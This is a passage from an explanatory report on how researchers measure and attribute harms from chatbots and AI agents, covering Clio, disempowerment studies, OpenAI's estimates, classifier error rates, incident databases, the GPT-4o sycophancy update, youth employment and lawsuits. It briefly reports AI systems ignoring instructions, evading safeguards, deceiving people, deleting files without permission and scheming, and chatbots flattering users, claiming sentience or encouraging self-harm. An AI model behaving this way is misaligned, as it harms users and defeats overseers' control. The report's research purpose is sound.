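Clio first uses a model to summarise each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. It then converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A request to fix a Python error and a question about why a script keeps crashing would probably be in the same group. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description. Clio then arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings, so that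 analysts can browse the descriptions and counts instead of the conversations.

To protect privacy further, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information, including details about a small business or village. Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. But these protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explores how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output.

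This method's main advantage is that analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam, a kind of misuse that can be invisible in any single conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort because people change the subject. The published results also exclude business customers and developers who build products on Anthropic's models, so they can't show how an employer uses Claude to assess job applicants. Clio also discards groups below a minimum size to protect the people in them, so if ten people had the same unusual crisis, the analysts might never learn of it.

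### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that disempower users. They consider a person disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that her family is spying on her, declare that her boyfriend is a bad person, or write every message she sends him.

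The study analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out the 93% that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two types were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

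Rates differed widely between topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because few people who regret a message return to tell the chatbot. That is likely, but false alarms by the classifier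 would inflate the figures.

The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, consistent with the earlier experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot. These conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to these models, partly because the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

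### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both users and messages. The table also shows how many people each share would represent, assuming 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, roughly the figure Sharma and colleagues cite for that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
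|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows together would double-count people who show more than one sign. The rate of emotional attachment is five times lower when OpenAI counts messages instead of users, because most messages from an attached user are about something else. For suicide, the two columns also use different definitions, since the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure includes only explicit ones.

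These are signs in text, and OpenAI did not diagnose anyone. The estimates also can't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Some people in any population this large will be suicidal or psychotic, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The attachment figure covers a much narrower group than the 33% of British adults who had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

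OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of standards OpenAI had written. This estimate measures the model's behaviour, and OpenAI gave no figures on whether users fared better after the update. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagreed about what a good answer was.

### Why rare events are hard to count

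Both companies use classifiers to find rare cases among a huge number of ordinary ones. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. If researchers know both, they can correct the flagged share:

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of users, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The sensitivity and specificity are hypothetical because OpenAI's announcement includes no error rates for its estimates and no indication of whether they are already adjusted for false positives. The true share would be (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.056%, just over a third of the flagged share.

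Among a million users, about 556 are real cases, and the classifier finds 500 of them. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 999,444 people, but that adds about 1,000 false alarms, so two thirds of the flags are wrong. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Small changes in specificity make a large difference. The next table keeps the flagged share at 0.15% and the sensitivity at 90%.

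| Invented specificity | True share |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.156% |
| 99.95% | 0.111% |
| 99.9% | 0.056% |
| 99.85% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms account for every flag. Sensitivity matters less than specificity here. If the classifier found only 60% of real cases, with a specificity of 99.9%, the true share would rise only from 0.056% to 0.083%.

Classifier errors can also distort trends. If the flagged share rose from 0.15% to 0.20% with unchanged error rates, the true share would have doubled. But the flagged share would rise by the same amount if the true share stayed the same and specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.85%, which could happen if users started writing more fiction about suicide or the company changed the classifier. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with these.

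To distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from 99.85%, people would have to label well over 10,000 ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with human labels on 50 conversations. It chose the same severity level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is enough to support the broad pattern, such as the gap between relationships and software, but not to establish that 0.076% is correct. An error of one level also matters a great deal when only severe cases are counted. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

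An easier check is to read a sample of the flagged conversations and count how many are real cases. In the example above, a third of the flags would be correct, so correctly flagged cases would make up 0.05% of conversations. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.056% again. But this check requires people to read users' conversations, which companies built systems like Clio to avoid.

### Conversations donated by users

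For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected chat logs, without going through the companies, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Many of the 19 belonged to a support group, and one died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers wrote definitions of 28 kinds of message and had one of Google's Gemini models apply them to the logs. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Expressing romantic interest may prolong conversations, but people who intend to talk for a long time may also be more likely to express it.

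Because everyone had agreed to share their conversations, two researchers could read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, a check that is difficult with company logs. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones. Without this check, the team would have overstated the number of violent messages by about 60%. The model's labels are much less reliable for some of the other 26 kinds of message. Its labels for whether a chatbot had exaggerated its abilities matched those of human readers barely more often than would be expected by chance.

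After suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time (about seven cases). The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be an error, because it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence.

Donated logs can cover months of a person's life, whereas Sharma and colleagues could look at only one conversation at a time. Journalists had also confirmed some of the events described in the logs. But every participant in the donated-log study had reported harm, and the study excluded logs with no sign of delusions. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient, but many people who came to no harm may do the same, so this doesn't show that the behavior is dangerous. A better study would also include logs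 from equally heavy users who came to no harm. The sample also can't show how common such cases are.

Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful events, including borderline cases that could serve as early warnings. Researchers can also test newer models on donated logs, as in *DelusionEval* (2026), without needing a representative sample.

### Tracking agents through public tools

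Outsiders can learn something about AI agents without access to anyone's conversations. An agent needs tools to do anything beyond writing text, such as sending email, and developers publish many of these tools openly. Stein (2026) collected 177,436 of them from public websites for *How are AI agents used?*, the UK AISI study mentioned earlier. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

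Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or transferring money. Besides misleading its user, as a read-only agent can, an agent with action tools can also delete the user's files. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

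Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the collection and 90% of downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein also found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions. He tracked these in a trial with Britain's financial authorities. Before anyone reports a loss, a regulator could use such data to see that agents are gaining the ability to move money. Public tools can also be an early sign of wider use. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

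Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 *servers*, the packages that contain the tools, to download figures. Downloads record installations, so a tool tried once counts the same as one that runs a thousand times a day. The figures leave out private tools, tools that run on remote computers and the ready-made connections inside products like ChatGPT. Stein acknowledges that the download figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. As a partial check, he looked at recorded uses on one of the websites, where IT tools made up about 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads.

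The study measures what agents could do and roughly how many people have given them the means to do it, but it can't show whether an agent with access to a bank account ever paid the wrong person.

### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Incident databases start from reports of harm instead. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and human editors choose which to include and group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that relies more on automation. It draws on news coverage, and AI writes the summaries. The monitor can probably cover more events, but human editors are better placed to notice that two articles describe the same accident. Both are much more likely to include a dramatic failure than a gradual harm, such as a user slowly ceasing to see her friends. Legal duties to report incidents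 could add some cases that never reach a journalist.

The two databases also have no settled rule for what counts as one incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in its monitor, about a study that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, carried out with funding from UK AISI. The study covers nearly 700 cases of AI systems that ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people, including some that deleted emails and files without permission. Counting the monitor's entries would therefore count these hundreds of cases as one incident.

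*Scheming in the wild* (Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 incidents, and the monthly number was 4.9 times as high in the last month as in the first. This is good evidence that people were reporting more incidents, but concluding that AI systems were misbehaving more often would also require knowing how much people were using them.

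Suppose that there were 20 incidents in the first month and 98 in the last, and that people gave agents one million tasks in the first month. If they gave agents 4.9 million tasks in the last month, the rate of incidents per task would not have changed. If they gave two million, it would have risen to about two and a half times the original rate, and if they gave ten million, it would have roughly halved.

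Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this isn't the missing rate either, because people tend to share funny or alarming conversations and hardly anyone posts about an agent that completed a routine task such as renaming files. Shane and colleagues checked whether people had become more interested in the subject. Posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold over the same period, much less than the incidents, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The check doesn't show how much of the rest came from heavier use. Downloads of agent tools could serve as a rough denominator, but they come mostly from developers, who may not be the people posting on X. The number of tasks people give agents each month would be better, but only the companies that run the agents could supply it.

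## Attributing harm to a change in capability

Even a perfect count of the tasks people give their agents would show only whether incidents per task had risen, not whether a new model caused the rise. To attribute harm to the model, researchers have to estimate how much harm would have occurred if the developer had not released it and everything else had stayed the same. The release caused the difference between that amount and the harm that did occur. Nobody can observe the world without the release, so researchers have to find a substitute for it.

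### What people would have used instead

How much harm a release adds depends on how much harm would occur without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for estimating this added harm, or marginal risk, for open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. Analysts specify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without open models, and examine existing defences. They then give evidence of the added risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their uncertainties and assumptions.

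An estimate of how much harm a model adds through scam emails should start with the scams that already succeed and the spam filters that already stop many others. A model that writes better emails adds little if the filters mostly block emails based on the sender. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also traced some disagreements about misuse to studies that had covered different steps of their framework for assessing risk and made different assumptions.

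The choice of comparison can make almost any release look harmless. If each new model increases some harm by 10% over its predecessor, no single release adds much, but after ten releases the harm is about 2.6 times as high as at the start. Comparing a model with its competitors has a similar problem. If a company had held its model back, many of its users would have switched to a rival's, so the company can fairly argue that its release made little difference. Its competitors can argue the same, even if the companies together cause a lot of harm.

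A release rarely changes capability alone. The new model may refuse different requests or flatter people more, and it may come with a voice mode or a longer memory. The developer may cut the price, and the publicity may attract people who have never used a chatbot. A regulator deciding whether a release was a mistake needs to know the combined effect of these changes, but an evaluator testing whether capability scores predict harm needs to know the effect of capability with the rest held constant, which is much harder to estimate.

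### Breaking down a rise in reports

Recorded harm is the product of four quantities:

*reports = users × exposed uses per user × harm per exposed use × share of harms reported*

A use is exposed when the user encounters the behaviour that might cause harm, such as medical advice from a chatbot. In the invented example below, monthly reports rise sixfold after a release.

| | Before | After | Change |
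|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | ×2 |
| Exposed uses per user | 10 | 15 | ×1.5 |
| Harm per exposed use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | ×1 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 20% | ×2 |
| Reports | 10 | 60 | ×6 |

Actual harms tripled, from 100 to 300, because exposed uses tripled while the risk per exposed use stayed the same. Reported harms rose sixfold because the share of harms that were reported also doubled. A newspaper might wrongly conclude from the reported figures that the new model is six times as dangerous. If the new model attracted the extra users, its release still caused some of the 200 additional harms, even though the model was no more harmful per use.

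The constant rate of harm could also be misleading. If the new users are less vulnerable than the old ones, the rate can stay the same while the model becomes more harmful to everyone.

The share of the 50 extra reports attributed to the growth in users depends on how it is calculated, because the factors multiply one another. If only the number of users had changed, reports would have risen from 10 to 20, an increase of 10. If everything except the number of users had changed, there would have been 30 reports instead of 60, a difference of 30. Anyone who attributes a certain share of a rise to one factor therefore has to explain how they divided the rise.

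Outsiders usually have only the last row of this table. The rising count of scheming incidents on X is one example.

### Four ways to estimate the effect

The most reliable design is random assignment of model versions, which companies call an A/B test. The developer gives some users the new model, leaves others on the old one and compares their outcomes. This assumes that one group's model doesn't affect the other group's outcomes. The assumption fails for fraud, because a scammer with the new model may defraud someone who uses the old one. A developer that tracks only its users' own losses would then attribute the harm to the old model.

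More often, an A/B test fails because it is too small or measures the wrong outcome. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers a serious harm each month with the old model, and the new model doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, the developer would need about 2.4 million users in each group for a month. Only the company that runs the product can run a test that large. Outside researchers can randomly assign volunteers to different models, but they can afford to recruit far fewer people.

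Anyone with dated records, such as a hospital or a journalist, can make a *before-and-after comparison* around a release. The comparison assumes that harm would otherwise have stayed level or continued along its earlier trend. It typically fails because something else changed at the same time. For instance, a model released in early September coincides with many schools reopening, which may change both how much students use chatbots and how unhappy they are. The comparison is much more convincing if the developer later reverses the change and harm falls again, because any other cause would have to start and stop on the same days.

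*Difference-in-differences* uses a group without access to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer releases a model in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Between February and April, calls to crisis lines that mention a chatbot rise from 40 to 60 per million people in Canada and from 50 to 62 in Australia. A before-and-after comparison in Canada alone would give an estimated effect of 20 calls per million people. Subtracting Australia's increase of 12 lowers the estimate to 8.

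This design assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the release. If they would instead have changed by the same percentage, Canada would have reached about 50 calls without the model, and the effect would be about 10. When the assumption fails, it is usually because the groups were already diverging, which is likely when a developer gives paying subscribers access first. If access is staggered, an analyst could also get a biased estimate by using Canada as the comparison for Australia after June, because the effect in Canada may still be growing. Developers are in the best position to run this design because they choose the order of access and could randomise it. Economists and public agencies can also run it if they know the access dates and have records of the outcome.

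A *dose-response* study compares people or places with different amounts of exposure, assuming their outcomes would otherwise be similar. It typically fails because people choose their own dose, as when lonely people talk to a chatbot for longer. The companionship trial avoided this by assigning the chatbot's warmth at random, but that requires control over the model. Anyone without it can still run a weaker version using survey answers or employment records.

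These designs isolate the effect of capability only if the model versions differ in nothing else. The persuasion research came close to meeting this condition because it used open models of different sizes that had received the same later training. Commercial releases rarely allow such a clean comparison.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that changed ChatGPT's behaviour for a few days. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

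The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users gave a thumbs up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even OpenAI, with full access to the training process, could not immediately attribute the behaviour to a single change.

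Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a large gain in capability. The company's tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness could not detect the change, because a model can become more flattering without getting better or worse at mathematics. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it.

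That impression came from an A/B test, the strongest of the four designs. It measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so it was a sound test of whether people liked the model. But OpenAI had trained the model with a new reward for the same kind of approval, which made approval a poor way to check for flattery. If OpenAI had scored the same conversations for sycophancy or signs of distress, random assignment could have shown whether the update increased them.

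OpenAI's account contains no estimate of whether the update hurt anyone. Because OpenAI reversed the update, a before-and-after comparison would be unusually informative. OpenAI could run a classifier on conversations from the week before, the days of the update and the week after, to see whether signs of distress rose and fell with it. The end of the update period is slightly unclear because the model's instructions changed on Sunday. The comparison would also detect effects on mood better than effects on decisions, because restoring the old model would not reverse a decision such as leaving a job.

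At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A rare harm could therefore have affected many people without outsiders noticing, since a few hundred extra crises over one weekend would be unlikely to show up in national health statistics.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Researchers can also study this abrupt change, but it is less useful for isolating the effects of flattery because users had to move to models that differed in many other ways.

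### The employment gap for young workers

In the dispute over young Americans' jobs, outsiders can measure the harm but don't know when its cause changed, which is the reverse of the problem with ChatGPT. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

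Employment in the exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with other occupations, it would have risen to 110, so it ended 19% below that level. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, and the rest comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. The 19% is therefore not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs.

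The study combines difference-in-differences with dose-response, using an occupation's exposure to AI as the dose. A general slump in software, for example, should have affected older programmers too, but older workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, rather than those where it mostly assists them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings descriptive and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect.

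Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that it is premature to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring, because many of the occupations most exposed to AI also moved to remote work. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Remote work could reduce junior hiring by making beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn. It would then be a *confounder*, a factor related to both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can make one look responsible for the other.

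One study examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When it considered exposure to AI alone, a large increase (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Exposure to remote work alone predicted about the same fall. When it considered both together, the remote work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Among otherwise similar firms and regions, those that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors.

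The timing gives their argument some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline, though it may have deepened it. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports economist Joshua Mask's finding that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earned less than others, while exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also consider the attribution to AI flawed, and other economists have since tested rising interest rates as an alternative explanation.

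Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adjusting for these factors. The table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using firms present in the data since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Employment gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15.2 |
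| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

In these data, remote work explains little of the gap. Young people's employment also lagged in exposed occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the studies disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined juniors mainly by their role, while the payroll study defined them by age.

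Adjusting for education changes the estimate much more, and the change is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, adjusting for education removes a source of error. But if AI replaces the kind of work that graduates learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The estimate with all three adjustments is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

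The trends were also not parallel before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost about 30. The decline had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and it then took the most exposed occupations about 17 points below where they had started. This continued decline is good evidence against a temporary pandemic effect, but weaker evidence against remote work, which is a lasting change and could keep reducing junior hiring for years.

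The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national census survey. The 95% confidence interval for the survey estimate ranged from the most exposed group being 5.5 points behind to its being 1.1 points ahead.

AI and remote work may have jointly caused the loss of junior office jobs. Forked Lightning suggests that the pandemic broke these jobs into separate tasks that computers could read, which made them easier to hand to AI. In that case, some jobs might have survived if only one of these changes had happened, and the two causes' shares of the loss would not add up to 100%.

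Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. In their September 2026 edition, which followed the revised payroll study, they still call it premature to blame AI. AI remains a plausible contributor to the gap, but nobody has established how large its share is.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, more capable models might not have caused its growth. By the same measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Models improved over that period, but employers also had another year to reorganise their work around the models they already had. Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times could help separate these explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider such comparisons promising but warn that firms choose when to adopt, often for reasons that also affect hiring.

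### Whether ChatGPT caused one person's death

Employment records might eventually show how many jobs AI removed, but not which applicants would otherwise have been hired. Courts have to decide whether AI harmed a particular person. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page about the case lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

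*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that the cases would be on hold until the court had a trial judge. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written from the plaintiffs' side, says the San Francisco court will handle pretrial work on shared questions about GPT-4o. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The causal claim in *Raine* therefore appears to be undecided.

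Coordination saves the courts from examining the design of GPT-4o a dozen times, but it can't settle what caused each death. A federal judge made a similar point in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's, even though both followed from the same conversations.

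The legal comparison also differs from the one at the start of this section. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the argument in *Raine* that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. For a claim of defective design, the natural comparison is with a safer ChatGPT rather than with no ChatGPT.

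### The probability of causation

Statistics about a population can sometimes help with an individual case. *Relative risk* is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not. From it, researchers can calculate the probability that the exposure caused a particular exposed person's harm:

*probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk*

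Suppose that 10 in every million people suffer some harm without using a chatbot, and 30 in every million similar people suffer it when they use one. The relative risk is 3. Of the 30 cases among users, 10 would have happened anyway and the chatbot caused the other 20. The numbers don't show which 20, so the probability that the chatbot caused any particular case is 20 out of 30, or (3 − 1) ÷ 3, which is about 67%.

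At a relative risk of 2 the probability of causation is 50%, and at 1.5 it is 33%. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a relative risk above 2 can serve as a threshold, but only if several assumptions hold.

The relative risk has to reflect cause and effect. If people in crisis turn to chatbots, users will have a higher rate of suicide even if chatbots have no effect on it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable relative risk of suicide from chatbot use.

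The formula also assumes that the exposure never protects anyone. Suppose that a chatbot talks 5 of the original 10 people out of harming themselves but drives 5 others to it. There are still 10 cases per million, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the chatbot caused half of the cases among its users. When a product helps some people and harms others, the formula gives only a minimum, so the product can be more likely than not to have caused a case even if the relative risk is below 2. The formula can also understate the probability when an exposure brings forward a harm that would have happened later anyway, because a long study would count the same number of cases in both groups.

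The result is also an average for everyone in the study. Most people who use ChatGPT ask it about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so the relative risk for all users would be of very little use in the case of a teenager who discussed suicide with it. A lawyer would want figures for people with a similar history who had similar conversations. But a group that resembles the teenager more closely contains fewer people, so the estimate of its relative risk is less certain.

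Individual cases therefore depend heavily on other evidence, such as chat logs and medical records. The complaint over Soelberg's death claims that the killings would not have happened without his relationship with ChatGPT, but it also mentions his divorce and problems with alcohol. The allegations by the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, are easier to check. According to IBTimes UK, they allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. Tests after her death reportedly found the drug at a fifth of the minimum effective level, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

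If those allegations are true, each step left a record. They remain unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. The family would still have to address the possibility that she would have stopped the medication without ChatGPT. The family does specify a safer product, which would treat prescription advice as off-limits, just as OpenAI's rules already treat reproducing copyrighted text.

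Other suits may depend less on individual causation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. A state that challenges a company's practices generally does not have to prove what caused one person's death, so evidence about how a chatbot behaves across all its users may be more useful in such a case than in *Raine*.

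## How the results are used, and whether the field should stand apart

A company about to release a model doesn't have the years a court can spend establishing what a chatbot did to one person, so it has to decide in advance which test results would make it hold the model back. Leading AI companies do this in *safety frameworks*, documents that set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. A company can still study a danger that isn't in its framework, but the findings don't trigger any set response. In 2025, OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions, five months apart, about whether their frameworks should cover persuasion.

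### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. It graded each risk from "low" to "critical", and OpenAI rated o1 a medium persuasion risk. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The route to the harm must be *plausible*, and the capability must be *measurable* by tests that closely track the potential for harm. The harm must be *severe*, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be *net new*, meaning that people could not have caused it with earlier tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it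 at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI says persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, but it doesn't assess them against each one. Its explanation cites the definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main obstacle. The persuasion experiments suggest two more obstacles. A laboratory score reveals little about how many people a chatbot will reach, so it doesn't closely track the potential for harm. Most of the change in opinion also fades within months, though the result of an election held in the meantime would still stand.

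Severity is hard to use as a test for this kind of harm. Most people would consider it serious if a chatbot changed the result of a national election, but the damage would be hard to express in deaths or dollars.

OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions from society, such as laws on showing where content came from. It still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing.

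OpenAI's framework has a second list for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for the first but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this list in the same update, committing itself to further research on them, but persuasion is on neither list.

### Google's threshold

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could use the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. They say the threshold builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that Google had developed new evaluations with human participants.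 Google DeepMind (2026) linked its manipulation experiments to the threshold.

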